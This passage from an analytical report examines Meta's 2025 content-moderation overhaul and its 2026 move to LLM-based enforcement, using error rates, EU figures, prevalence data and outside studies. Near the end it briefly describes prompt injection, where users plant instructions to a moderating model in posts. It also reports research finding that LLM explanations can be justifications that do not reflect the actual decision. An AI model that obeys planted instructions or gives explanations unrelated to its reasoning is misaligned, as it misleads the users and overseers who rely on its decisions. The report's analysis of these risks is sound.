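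This calculation is rough. The implied total for 2025 may leave out some kinds of enforcement, since Meta's precision measure does not cover everything. Removals also rise and fall with the amount of spam that attackers post. Engadget reported that spam removals on Facebook halved from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, and Meta's policy changes may explain only part of that drop.

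The bug in the fourth quarter of 2025 shows how quickly the number of mistakes can change. Meta did not say how long it lasted, what caused it, or whether it affected both apps. If false positives were at the level Nightingale reported, Meta was making about 4 million mistakes a week. A bug that doubled them for one week would have added 4 million wrongful removals but raised the quarterly total by only about 8%. Meta could then fairly call its quarterly rate of mistakes steady, even though many people would have lost posts for no reason.

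### Evidence from the European Union

European law requires Meta to publish its automation overturn rate, the percentage of automated actions that it later reverses. For April to September 2024, before the overhaul, Meta (2024) reported a combined rate of 7.47% for Facebook and Instagram. For the first half of 2025, Meta reported 4.1%, a fall of about 45%.

This rate is the best published evidence that accuracy improved, because it is not a raw count and Meta defined it the same way both times. It also covers a region outside the United States, the country where Meta claimed its first successes. But Meta calls it only an approximate indicator, noting that some actions it reverses were not errors and that it never reverses some errors. The rate can also fall if fewer people appeal or if Meta becomes less willing to reverse its decisions.

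Figures on appeals from the same two reports are less encouraging. They cover ordinary, non-advertising posts that Meta removed from Facebook in the EU, whether software or a person made the decision:

| | April–September 2024 | January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about removals | 3.51 million | 2.25 million |
| Posts restored after a complaint | 872,000 | 786,000 |
| Restored posts as a share of complaints | 25% | 35% |

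Complaints fell by 36%, as one would expect if Meta removed fewer posts, but the number of posts it restored fell by only 10%. For adult nudity and sexual activity, the number restored rose from about 80,000 to 218,000, and the share of complaints that succeeded rose from 26% to 55%. For hate speech, that share fell only slightly, from 13% to 12%.

The success rate of appeals could have risen even if removals did not become less accurate. Meta had assigned more staff to appeals, so it may have corrected more of its mistakes, and people with weak cases may have stopped appealing. Some restored posts also date from earlier periods. Even so, restored posts fell by only 10%, while Meta reported at about the same time that its mistakes in the United States had halved.

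For Facebook posts in the first half of 2025, Meta reported rates above the overall 4.1% in all 24 official EU languages, ranging from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. The rate was 10.7% for English, 18.5% for German, 20.6% for Spanish and 23.1% for Italian. The overall rate must therefore include many other automated actions that Meta seldom reverses, though Meta did not say which.

Meta reversed automated removals in Italian more than twice as often as in English, even though Italian is widely used. Some of the variation between languages may come from differences in how often people appeal. The 2024 report doesn't break down reversals by language, so it is impossible to tell whether the gap was closing.

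In the second half of 2025, the EU began requiring large platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation in a common format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results. Meta reported precision of 96% for Facebook and 97% for Instagram, and an "accuracy" of 100% for both.

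Accuracy in this sense is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave harmless posts alone. It has the same weakness as the 0.1% figure. If 100 posts out of 10,000 break the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99% accurate.

The precision figures, which cover only automated moderation in the EU, are more informative. They are higher than Meta's worldwide figures for the same months, which also include decisions by human reviewers. Differences between regions or in how precision was measured could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that people make most of the mistakes.

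Meta doesn't usually publish recall, the share of rule-breaking items that its systems catch, but the EU reports also include it. Trujillo and colleagues show that Meta reported a recall of 52% for its automated systems on Facebook and 73% on Instagram. If the Facebook figures are accurate, for every 100 items that broke the rules, software caught 52 and wrongly acted on about two that didn't. User reports and human reviewers may have caught some of the 48 that software missed.

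The platforms may calculate recall differently. TikTok reported 94%, while YouTube reported 0.15% for posts by users, which is hard to take literally. Meta's combination of high precision and much lower recall fits the trade-off Zuckerberg announced in January. But these reports began only in the second half of 2025, so they cannot show how much recall Meta gave up.

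## Did harmful content increase after the 2025 changes?

Facebook users saw more violent and graphic content after the 2025 changes, and Meta attributed part of the increase to its effort to make fewer enforcement mistakes. The evidence on other kinds of harmful content is weaker. Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. During 2025, Meta changed how it labels the samples used for that estimate.

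Meta claims that the prevalence of harmful content stayed broadly stable. It first said this in February 2025, seven weeks after it announced the overhaul. In *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025), it wrote that it had not seen "any meaningful impact on prevalence", although it had stopped proactively removing certain content. Meta repeated the claim in its later reports but listed exceptions each time.

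### Changes in prevalence

The biggest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook. This category covers posts that glorify violence or celebrate suffering, and is separate from threats and incitement. The table gives Meta's estimates and its explanation for each change:

| Quarter | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | (starting point) |
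| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Increased, but Meta's summary gives no figure | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review workflows, which affect labeling |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
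| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Measured prevalence tripled in 18 months, from 6 or 7 in every 10,000 views to 20 or 21. Some of that increase may be due to how prevalence was measured.

The clearest evidence of a real increase is from the first half of 2025. When Meta explained the first-quarter rise, which was between 30% and 50%, it did not mention any change in measurement. In August, Meta said it had since taken steps to limit the second-quarter rise, such as improving its enforcement guidance. It would have had little reason to take those steps if only the labels had changed. This is good evidence that the trade-off Zuckerberg described in January was real.

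The third-quarter figure, about twice the first-quarter level, is harder to interpret because Meta attributed that quarter's rise "largely" to changes in how reviewers label samples. Without a second-quarter figure, readers can't tell how much of the doubling happened before the labeling changed. Meta's explanation is plausible, since it had reported the same effect on the same category a year earlier. It said in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) that better training had led its labelers to recognize more violations. If that happened again in 2025, people had already been seeing more violent content than Meta's earlier estimates showed.

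Meta attributed the fourth-quarter fall of about a fifth to changes in detection. A year earlier, adjustments to detection had coincided with a rise in violent content on Instagram. Meta's detection choices can therefore noticeably change what people see within a single quarter.

In the first half of 2026, prevalence rose by about a third on Facebook and by about half on Instagram, where it went from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributed the increase to events it did not name. News events can lead people to share more graphic footage, but how much of it others see also depends on how much Meta catches, so it is unclear whether Meta's earlier, broader enforcement would have kept the increase smaller.

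Meta also reported changes in bullying and in adult nudity and sexual activity:

| Content | Period | Change in prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying, Facebook | Fourth quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| Bullying, Facebook | Third quarter of 2025 | Increased, no figure in summary | Largely reviewer training and labeling |
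| Nudity, Instagram | Second quarter of 2025 | Increased, no figure in summary | Better measurement, with no actual increase in views |
| Nudity, both apps | Third quarter of 2025 | Increased, no figure in summary | Largely reviewer training and labeling |
| Nudity, Instagram | Third to fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and labeling |
| Nudity, Facebook | Fourth quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | LLMs used to close gaps in enforcement |

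The first rise in bullying was real, according to Meta, but small. The ranges before and after it meet at 0.07%, and the new level was no higher than the 0.08% Meta had reported in 2022. The increases in nudity may be mostly or entirely due to how it was measured.

The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell by more than a quarter, the only improvement in prevalence that Meta has credited to LLMs in these reports. This is a promising result for the new AI systems, but Meta was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, so its measurement method may have changed in the same period as its enforcement.

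The accounting firm EY examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated. But it cautioned that different acceptable ways of measuring can give materially different results, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022).

Meta's claim of stability "across most problem areas" is also hard to check, because it publishes prevalence for few of them. *Meta — Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Maynard's dataset of the company's figures, has prevalence estimates for Facebook in five of about 16 policy areas. Three of those five were exceptions to that stability in the third quarter of 2025, when nudity, violent content and bullying all increased on Facebook.

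### Fewer removals

Meta acted on much less content after January 2025, especially under its hateful conduct policy. Engadget reported that Meta acted on 3.4 million items of hateful conduct on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018.

The fall in removals of hateful content had reached 79% by July 2026, according to figures put to Meta executive Benjamin Good at an Australian royal commission on antisemitism. Australia set up the inquiry after gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in December 2025. GCN's *Removal of hateful content on Meta dropped 79% following LGBTQ+ policy changes* gave the figure for all of Meta's platforms, while The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can’t measure antisemitism* gave it for Facebook alone.

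Meta acknowledged in May 2025 that its proactive rate, the share of this content it found before users did, had fallen across a range of policy areas, partly because it was trying to make fewer mistakes. Social Media Today reported that proactive action on bullying had dropped by 20% by the third quarter, and the proactive rate for hateful conduct had fallen significantly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used Meta's data to compare the six months before the overhaul with the six months after. Proactive removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026). User reports, which Meta now relies on more, rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If both sets of numbers count items that Meta acted on, the proactive share fell from about 92% to 83%.

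Malcolm Byrne, an Irish member of parliament, said Facebook had refused to remove any of the hate speech he had reported since the changes, according to GCN. This is one person's experience, and the new rules may have allowed some of the posts.

A fall in removals doesn't by itself show that harm increased. Removals can fall because people post less harmful material, because the rules allow more, because Meta makes fewer mistakes or because it misses more violations. For example, Engadget reported that Facebook removed 1 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2025, down from 1.4 billion in the previous quarter. Over roughly the same period, Meta lowered its estimate of the share of users who are fake from 5% to 4%, according to Social Media Today. If that estimate is right, Meta may have removed fewer fake accounts partly because there were fewer to find.

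The amount of content Meta acts on can also fall because of a technical error. In the first quarter of 2025, Facebook acted on less content from organized hate groups, and Meta blamed the drop on a bug that it had since fixed.

A fall in removals also does not show that enforcement became more accurate. Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the 79% fall for hateful conduct. Meta estimated that one to two of every ten removals overall were mistakes. If that rate also held for hateful conduct, eliminating every mistake would have reduced removals by at most 20%. Even if 40% of the removals had been mistakes, eliminating them would account for only about half of the fall. Unless people suddenly posted much less hate, most of the rest must be posts that the new rules allow and violating posts that Meta no longer catches. Meta has not published how many posts are in each group.

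Meta still looks proactively for child exploitation, which American companies report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Meta's reports to the center rose from over 2 million in the last quarter of 2024 to over 2.6 million a year later. Reports about inappropriate interactions with children, such as an adult soliciting images from a minor, rose from over 150,000 to over 660,000. These increases may reflect more abuse, better detection or both, so they are as hard to interpret as the decreases elsewhere. They do fit Meta's statement that it would concentrate on the gravest violations.

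### Projections and surveys

Early in 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. It also estimated that 277 million more harmful posts a year could appear on Facebook and Instagram, according to NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*. The center made this projection before there was any data on the effects of the overhaul. Its accuracy depends on how much proactive enforcement Meta stopped and how many of the posts Meta used to remove were harmful.

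The later figures suggest that the 97% warning was too pessimistic. In CCDH's own comparison, proactive removals fell by about half. They dropped by 17.8 million in six months, or about 36 million a year at that rate, far below the projected 277 million. The projection must have covered more kinds of content, though, because before the overhaul Meta was making only about 70 million proactive removals a year in the areas CCDH later compared.

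In June 2025, the advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of 7,000 active users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads (UltraViolet, *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms*, 2025). They concluded that harmful content had increased and that vulnerable users were censoring themselves. GLAAD said harmful content had "surged", and the groups called on Meta to commission an independent review.

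The respondents were mainly women and LGBTQ people, so the results do not represent Meta's users as a whole. People who had seen or suffered abuse may also have been more willing to answer. Because the survey was taken after the overhaul, it relied on people's memories of what the platforms were like before, and respondents may have counted as harmful some posts that Meta's rules allow. The survey is therefore poor evidence of how much rule-breaking content increased, but better evidence that many people in the groups most affected by the new rules felt less safe.

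Meta declined to comment on the survey, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. Meta had reported that prevalence was largely unchanged, but the groups said this did not reflect users' experience of targeted hate. Both could be right, since the average across all views can stay flat while a small group receives much more abuse.

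Academic researchers do not appear to have published a comparison of speech on Meta's platforms before and after January 2025. The most detailed outside measurement comes from CCDH, which had predicted that abuse would rise.

### Abuse of members of Congress

*Safety Off*, a CCDH study published in June 2026, examined nearly 8 million Facebook comments on posts by 100 members of the US House of Representatives, 50 from each party. The comments came from the six months before and the six months after the overhaul. CCDH used OpenAI's language models to identify comments that probably broke Meta's rules on violence and incitement, hateful conduct, or bullying and harassment.

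WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* reports that the researchers applied Meta's current rules to both periods, so a comment that Meta now allows did not count in either. This is a strength of the study, because the loosening of the rules can't have distorted the comparison.

Abusive comments rose from 24,000 to 78,000, as Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reported. Lawmakers of both parties received more threats, including calls for murder, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026). But the total number of comments in the sample also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these totals, take that growth into account:

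| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 comments before | Per 10,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

The number of violent threats quadrupled, but their share of all comments rose by about two-thirds. The share of hateful comments rose by about 70%. The share of bullying did not change, so the growth in comments can entirely explain the growth in bullying. Threats and hateful conduct grew faster than the number of comments, as one would expect if Meta was catching less of them.

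The overhaul may have caused part of the growth in comments, because Meta had started recommending political content again. The share of comments that are threats is a better guide to Meta's enforcement than the number of threats, though the number matters more to a member of Congress, whatever caused the increase.

CCDH checked its results by hand and found them about 79% accurate, according to Ynet. This probably means that people agreed with the software on about 79% of the comments it flagged, because a 21% error rate across all comments would mean about 1.6 million errors, 16 times the number of comments flagged. At 79% accuracy, about 1,400 of the flagged threats from before the change and 6,000 of those from after it would be genuine. The increase would still be about fourfold if the software was equally reliable in both periods.

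The study is less convincing about the cause. The first period included a presidential election and the second began around the time Trump returned to office, so people may have become angrier at Congress for reasons unrelated to Meta. CCDH cited the US Capitol Police, who say threats against members of Congress have reached historic levels in recent years. A similar count on a platform that did not change its rules would help separate the two explanations, but neither Ynet nor Security Management mentions one.

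Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025" and that it could not comment fully without reviewing the research in detail. Ynet reported that WIRED had given Meta examples of the comments in advance and that Meta did not address them. Ynet also reported that many of the comments cited as evidence disappeared shortly before publication. If Meta removed them, it presumably agreed that they broke its rules.

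Meta's answer does not contradict the study, because an extra 54,000 abusive comments over six months would not show up in a prevalence estimate for the whole of Facebook, even though they were aimed at only 100 people.

### What prevalence misses

The same problem applies to any small group. Suppose 1,000 people each view 100 posts, and 20 of those 100,000 views are of hateful posts. Prevalence is then 0.02%, roughly the level of hateful conduct that Good gave to the Australian commission, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta*. Prevalence is the same whether 20 people each see one hateful post or one person sees all 20, which would be a fifth of the posts that person views.

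Rounding can hide changes at such low levels. If Meta rounds to the nearest hundredth of a percent, a published figure of 0.02% can mean anything from 0.015% to 0.025%, so prevalence could rise by half without changing the published figure. Prevalence also counts a view of a death threat the same as a view of a mild insult that breaks the rules.

Prevalence also excludes posts that Meta's looser rules now allow, because it counts only views of posts that break the current rules. Meta now allows the statement "trans people don't exist", for example, according to GCN's account of a document the commission examined.

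For example, suppose 20 of every 100,000 views are of posts that break the old rules, and new rules then allow half of those posts. Measured prevalence falls from 0.02% to 0.01%. If views of both the newly allowed posts and the still-banned posts then double, measured prevalence returns to 0.02%, even though views of posts that break the old rules have doubled to 40 per 100,000. Meta's statement that hateful conduct did not increase in 2025 is compatible with such an increase. To rule it out, Meta would have to label a sample of recent posts under the old rules as well, and it has not published such a comparison.

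A large change in one country can also have little effect on overall prevalence. Meta said its first steps to reduce mistakes were limited to the United States, but its summaries do not give prevalence by country. If Americans accounted for a tenth of all views and saw twice as much bullying as before, overall prevalence would rise by only a tenth, such as from 0.070% to 0.077%.

At Australia's royal commission on antisemitism, Good denied that Meta's greater reliance on user reports had led to more antisemitic content, according to Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at antisemitism royal commission*. But The Australian Jewish News reported that Good also said Meta does not track hateful conduct by the group it targets, and that none of the major platforms could tell from their own data whether antisemitism was rising or falling. The commission had heard earlier that antisemitic content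 across social media had increased about fivefold since November 2023. That figure includes other companies' platforms and starts more than a year before Meta's overhaul, so it can't show whether Meta's changes increased antisemitic content.

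## If automation caused the mistakes, why did Meta turn to more AI?

In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that mistakes made up "the vast majority of censorship" on Meta's platforms, and he blamed automated filters for them. Meta narrowed the filters and put more people on appeals. The EFF welcomed Meta's recognition that automated flagging caused mistakes. In March 2026 Meta planned to give AI much more of the enforcement work and outside reviewers less, which can look like a reversal.

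The two positions are compatible if the problem was the particular software Meta was using, and Meta never blamed automation as such. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) noted that, on the day of Zuckerberg's video, Kaplan wrote that Meta was using LLMs to give "a second opinion on some content before we take enforcement actions". In May 2025 Meta called AI one of its most effective tools for improving precision. Meta's plan to need less human review is harder to reconcile with its 2025 remedy, which included more of it.

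### How LLMs entered Meta's enforcement

Meta disclosed the shift in steps:

| Date | What Meta said about LLMs | What it said about human review |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | They give a second opinion on some posts before Meta acts | More staff for appeals, and several reviewers for more removals |
| May 2025 | They clear harmless posts from review queues and beat people in "select policy areas" | Reviewers can concentrate on posts that are more likely to break the rules |
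| December 2025 | They beat both automation and reviewers at detecting celebrity impersonation, and Meta will move to them over several years | Less human review where automation or LLMs can do the work |
| March 2026 | Meta is beginning to deploy "more advanced AI systems" | Fewer outside reviewers, with people keeping the most complex decisions |

In the first two of these uses, LLMs could only keep posts online. An LLM's second opinion could stop a removal, and a post that an LLM cleared from the queue stayed up. By December, Meta also wanted LLMs to find and remove more harmful content. This was a bigger change than switching from one kind of software to another, because an LLM's mistake could now take down a harmless post.

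Meta disclosed the plan, but it was easy to miss. The May and December items were both under "Other Integrity Updates", near the end of long reports. In May Meta did not name the policy areas where LLMs did better than people, and its August report had no update on them. The March newsroom post did not use the term "large language model". Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on LLMs.

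### A stricter filter or a better one

A company can reduce wrongful removals by making its software more cautious or by making it better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 posts break the rules. An old system catches 8,000 of them and also removes 2,000 harmless posts. The table compares it with the two alternatives, using invented numbers:

| System | Violating posts caught | Violating posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Precision | Recall |
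|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Old system with a higher threshold | 5,000 | 5,000 | 400 | 93% | 50% |
| Better model | 8,500 | 1,500 | 700 | 92% | 85% |

The higher threshold prevents the removal of 1,600 harmless posts but leaves up 3,000 more violating ones, almost two for each mistake avoided. The better model removes fewer harmless posts than the old system and also leaves up fewer violating ones.

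The 2025 changes resemble raising the threshold, although Meta also switched off some classifiers and gave others extra signals. For 2026, Meta promised a better model, saying in March that it believed the new systems could catch more severe violations with fewer mistakes.

The last two rows have almost the same precision, so Meta's precision figures alone can't show whether it has a better model or only a stricter filter. Recall would show the difference, but Meta doesn't publish an overall recall figure.

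The better model also makes more mistakes than the stricter filter, 700 compared with 400, because it removes many more posts. To catch 8,500 violating posts with only 400 mistakes, it would need a precision of almost 96%. Meta's promise of fewer mistakes is therefore easier to keep relative to its 2024 filters than to its narrower enforcement of late 2025.

### How classifiers and LLMs reach a decision

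A classifier learns a rule from examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study by Spotify researchers, describes the usual process. Experts write guidelines, and people use them to label a large set of posts as violating or not. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit the labels. The model never receives the written rule. If the company changes the rule, some of the old labels become wrong, and relabeling them is often impractical, according to the study.

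An LLM has already learned a great deal about language by predicting the next word in huge amounts of web text. A company can give it a prompt containing the written rule and a post, and ask whether the post breaks the rule. Changing the rule can then be as simple as editing a sentence. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a large part of the method's appeal. It would have been useful to Meta in January 2025, when the company rewrote rules that its classifiers had learned from years of labeled posts.

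Meta's own researchers have published a detailed account of one such system. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, trained LLMs on three enforcement tasks based on real data from Meta's products. Their system works as follows:

1. It combines an instruction, the policy and the content into one prompt. The example prompt also includes the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts.
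2. The LLM works through the policy step by step and writes out its reasoning.
3. It gives a verdict and a probability that the content breaks the policy.
4. The system counts the content as violating if the probability reaches a threshold, which the researchers set on test data to meet a target for precision or recall.

In symbols, the last step is:

violation if P(violation | instruction, policy, content) ≥ τ

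Here τ is the threshold. This step is essentially the same as in a classifier, so Meta still has to trade precision against recall when it uses LLMs. At best, LLMs give it better trade-offs to choose from.

An LLM's main advantage is probably that it can use more context. A classifier that processes only the words of the comment calling a former classmate a liar has little evidence of whether it was a joke. An LLM could also use the two people's earlier exchanges to detect that they often tease each other, if Meta includes those exchanges in the prompt. In one of Meta's early tests, an AI system detected an account takeover from a login at a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looked harmless on its own.

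Similarly, a classifier usually needs labeled examples of a new slang or code word to recognize it, while the word may already be in an LLM's training text, or staff can explain it in the prompt. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* notes that traditional classifiers struggle with satire and evolving language. Meta claims its new systems can adapt to regional code words, emoji meanings and niche subcultures.

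LLMs can also carry over some of what they know from one language to another, which helps explain how Meta expects to go far beyond the roughly 80 languages it covered before. But Neumann and colleagues list weaker performance outside English as one reason platforms do not yet widely let these models work independently. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees later complained that the company's AI missed nuance, particularly in other languages.

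LLMs may also need far fewer labeled examples. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and receives rewards for the better ones. Models trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat models that had learned directly from tens of thousands. Good labels are slow to produce, since expert reviewers typically train for a couple of months and then produce a few hundred a week. A method that needs only a few hundred excellent labels suits a small team of in-house experts better than a large vendor workforce, which fits the plan Meta announced three months later.

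The study also includes a real example of the improvement in the third row of the table. When the researchers increased the number of examples the model processed before each update, its recall at 90% precision on one task rose from 18% to 85%. The model caught more than four times as many violations, while the share of its flags that were wrong stayed at 10%. This shows that better training can raise recall without lowering precision. It does not show that LLMs beat Meta's old classifiers, because the researchers compared ways of training LLMs and used small models.

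### An outside test on Bluesky

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues compared LLMs with a system that a social network was using. They labeled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a smaller rival of Threads, and gave several models Bluesky's written policy. Their sample included 1,000 random posts, of which 2.7% were harmful.

On the random posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 did best, with a precision of 55% and a recall of 67%. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%. Gemini caught about 18 of the roughly 27 harmful posts and flagged about 15 harmless ones, while Bluesky's system caught about three and flagged no harmless ones.

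The researchers concluded that LLMs can substantially outperform Bluesky's system, based mainly on a measure that combines precision and recall. Gemini found many more violations, but almost half of the posts it flagged were harmless. That result is less encouraging for Meta, which chose in 2025 to miss more violations in order to remove fewer harmless posts.

Meta could probably do better than this, because the researchers used off-the-shelf models without the special training that Liu and colleagues describe, and did not tune a threshold for high precision. When given the full policy, Gemini and three other models flagged none of 1,000 posts from verified news media, universities and similar organizations, although two other general-purpose models flagged between 1.5% and 2%.

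The models also did much better where harmful posts were common. Among posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had already acted on, about 35% were harmful, and Gemini reached a precision of 80% and a recall of 87%. When few posts are harmful, even a low error rate on harmless posts produces many wrong flags relative to correct ones. An LLM that is accurate enough to review suspicious posts may therefore be too inaccurate to scan everything.

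Adding detailed rules to short descriptions of each violation roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to those of the human labelers. But Meta's policies run to about 26,000 words by the researchers' count, almost nine times as many as Bluesky's. Palla and colleagues cite research in which LLMs did worse as prompts got longer, well before the prompts reached the models' length limits. Meta may therefore need to give a model only the rules relevant to each post, and something else would have to select those rules first.

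### Weaknesses of LLMs

An LLM's decision can depend on how a rule is written as well as on what it means. Palla and colleagues warn that switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing the punctuation, can noticeably affect the results. *Case as Judge* (2026) also notes that minor changes to a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content. In the Bluesky test, 95–96% of decisions stayed the same when the researchers gave a model more or less of the policy, which suggests that the problem may be moderate for newer models. Even so, a company that edits a sentence to correct one type of mistake would have to check that the edit has not created others.

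Different models can also apply the same rule differently. In the Bluesky test, two models usually agreed, but one labeled some posts rude that the other labeled acceptable. The first more often cited the definition of rudeness, while the second more often cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers reviewed these cases and often disagreed with each other about which model was right, so the rules were part of the problem. If Meta replaces one model with another, some posts may get a different decision even though the Community Standards have not changed.

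High average accuracy can hide such differences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that four LLM classifiers, each scoring above 95% on a standard test of hate speech detection, applied their criteria inconsistently across the groups that posts targeted. Meta says it tests its systems for fairness, but its March documents give no results by group.

Reclaimed slurs are particularly hard to moderate because the same word can be an insult or a sign of belonging, depending on who uses it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts that members of the affected communities had labeled. None reliably agreed with the communities, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Several of the models were two years old,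 so current ones may do better, but the result suggests that a clearer written rule won't necessarily fix an LLM's mistakes. Meta has already had to restore a drag artist's video that it removed over a reclaimed slur.

The reasons an LLM gives don't always reflect how it made its decision. When Liu and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for correct verdicts, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models also produced justifications to fit an answer instead of reasoning from the content. Rewarding good reasoning as well reduced these problems. The Oversight Board's co-chairs hope AI will give users better explanations, but a fluent explanation that doesn't reflect the actual decision could make a wrongful removal harder to challenge.

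The scores can be unreliable too. Liu and colleagues found that an LLM that reasons first tends to give probabilities close to 0 or 1, because it has usually reached its conclusion before it produces the score. Raising the threshold then does little to separate confident decisions from doubtful ones. On one task, recall at 90% precision rose from 5% to 59% when the model had to give a first answer, reconsider the evidence and answer again. Meta's main tool for reducing mistakes in 2025 was a higher threshold, which works with an LLM only if the scores reflect how uncertain the model is.

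LLMs can also pick up people's mistakes. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Meta had trained its LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Appeal decisions are probably better examples than first decisions, since someone has looked at the post a second time. They still contain reviewers' errors, and any from before January 2025 may reflect rules that Meta has since dropped. If people review fewer posts, Meta will also have fewer human decisions to train its models on new slang or new kinds of abuse.

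Finally, users can try to manipulate an LLM by writing instructions to it in a post, a technique called prompt injection. Neumann and colleagues cite this as one reason a written policy alone can't guarantee how a model will behave. It is a particular concern for scams. Meta expects AI to do well against scammers who keep changing their tactics, but they have a strong incentive to find wording that misleads the model.

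The Oversight Board's leaders cautiously welcomed the plan. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues wrote that it could reduce wrongful removals, improve enforcement in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst content. They also wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language, although Meta had cited understanding of code words and slang as a strength of the new systems. LLMs may handle such language better than the old classifiers, but still not well enough to decide alone.

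### Continuity or a break?

Meta's aims have changed little. In January 2025 Kaplan told Fox News that Meta would still act against terrorism, drug sales and child sexual exploitation, and Meta named all three among its priorities again in March 2026. Four of the five early tests it described in March concerned scams, impersonation or stolen accounts. The fifth concerned adult sexual solicitation, which is not among Meta's examples of the most severe violations. Meta was also still trying to make fewer mistakes, and it had been using LLMs for this since the overhaul began.

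The 2026 plan also addresses a weakness of the 2025 changes, which reduced mistakes partly by reducing enforcement and let violent content on Facebook increase. A more accurate model would let Meta restore some of that enforcement without making as many mistakes as before, so the plan can be seen as the natural next step after the 2025 changes.

The changed role of people is the strongest reason to see the 2026 move as a break from 2025. In 2025 Meta used additional reviewers to catch the software's mistakes. Under what Meta calls "AI-first enforcement", AI does more of the reviewing itself. Neumann and colleagues argue that LLMs should only assist human decisions, because software can't be held responsible for them. Meta's plan, which the Oversight Board's co-chairs called a "significant shift", goes further than that for most posts.

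Meta could have used LLMs to improve its filters and still kept the same number of reviewers for appeals and difficult cases. Its decision to rely less on vendors also depends on the claim that AI can match or beat those reviewers, which the 2025 results did not test. Cost may also have influenced the decision, though Meta denies that it was the reason.

Meta may also break with its 2025 changes by looking for violations more widely. That year it stopped scanning for some kinds of violations and waited for user reports instead, because its filters made too many mistakes. If LLMs make fewer mistakes and can review posts more cheaply than people, Meta has much less reason to wait for reports. It said in March that the new systems could increase capacity in any language as needed, which it could not easily do with human reviewers.

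Cost still limits this. In the Bluesky test, Gemini cost $26 to $49 for 4,000 posts, or roughly one cent each. People produce at least 200 billion posts a quarter on Facebook and Instagram, and checking that many at that price would cost about $2 billion. Meta would pay less if it ran its own models, though its longer policies would add to the cost. It is more likely to use cheap classifiers to pick out suspicious posts and send only those to an LLM. This should also make the LLMs' decisions more precise, because their precision in the Bluesky test was much higher when harmful posts were common. Such a system could still cover every rule, as the old filters did.

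Meta has not said, in its three documents from March 2026 or elsewhere, whether it will still wait for a user report before acting on less severe violations. Zuckerberg said in January 2025 that Meta would "rely on" reports for these violations, but in its report that May, Meta said only that it was "relying more" on them, which left it free to act on some without a report. In December it wrote that the new models would improve review "across reports", which suggests that LLMs would judge posts that users had flagged. In March, however, it expected AI enforcement to expand "across more policy areas", without saying which ones.

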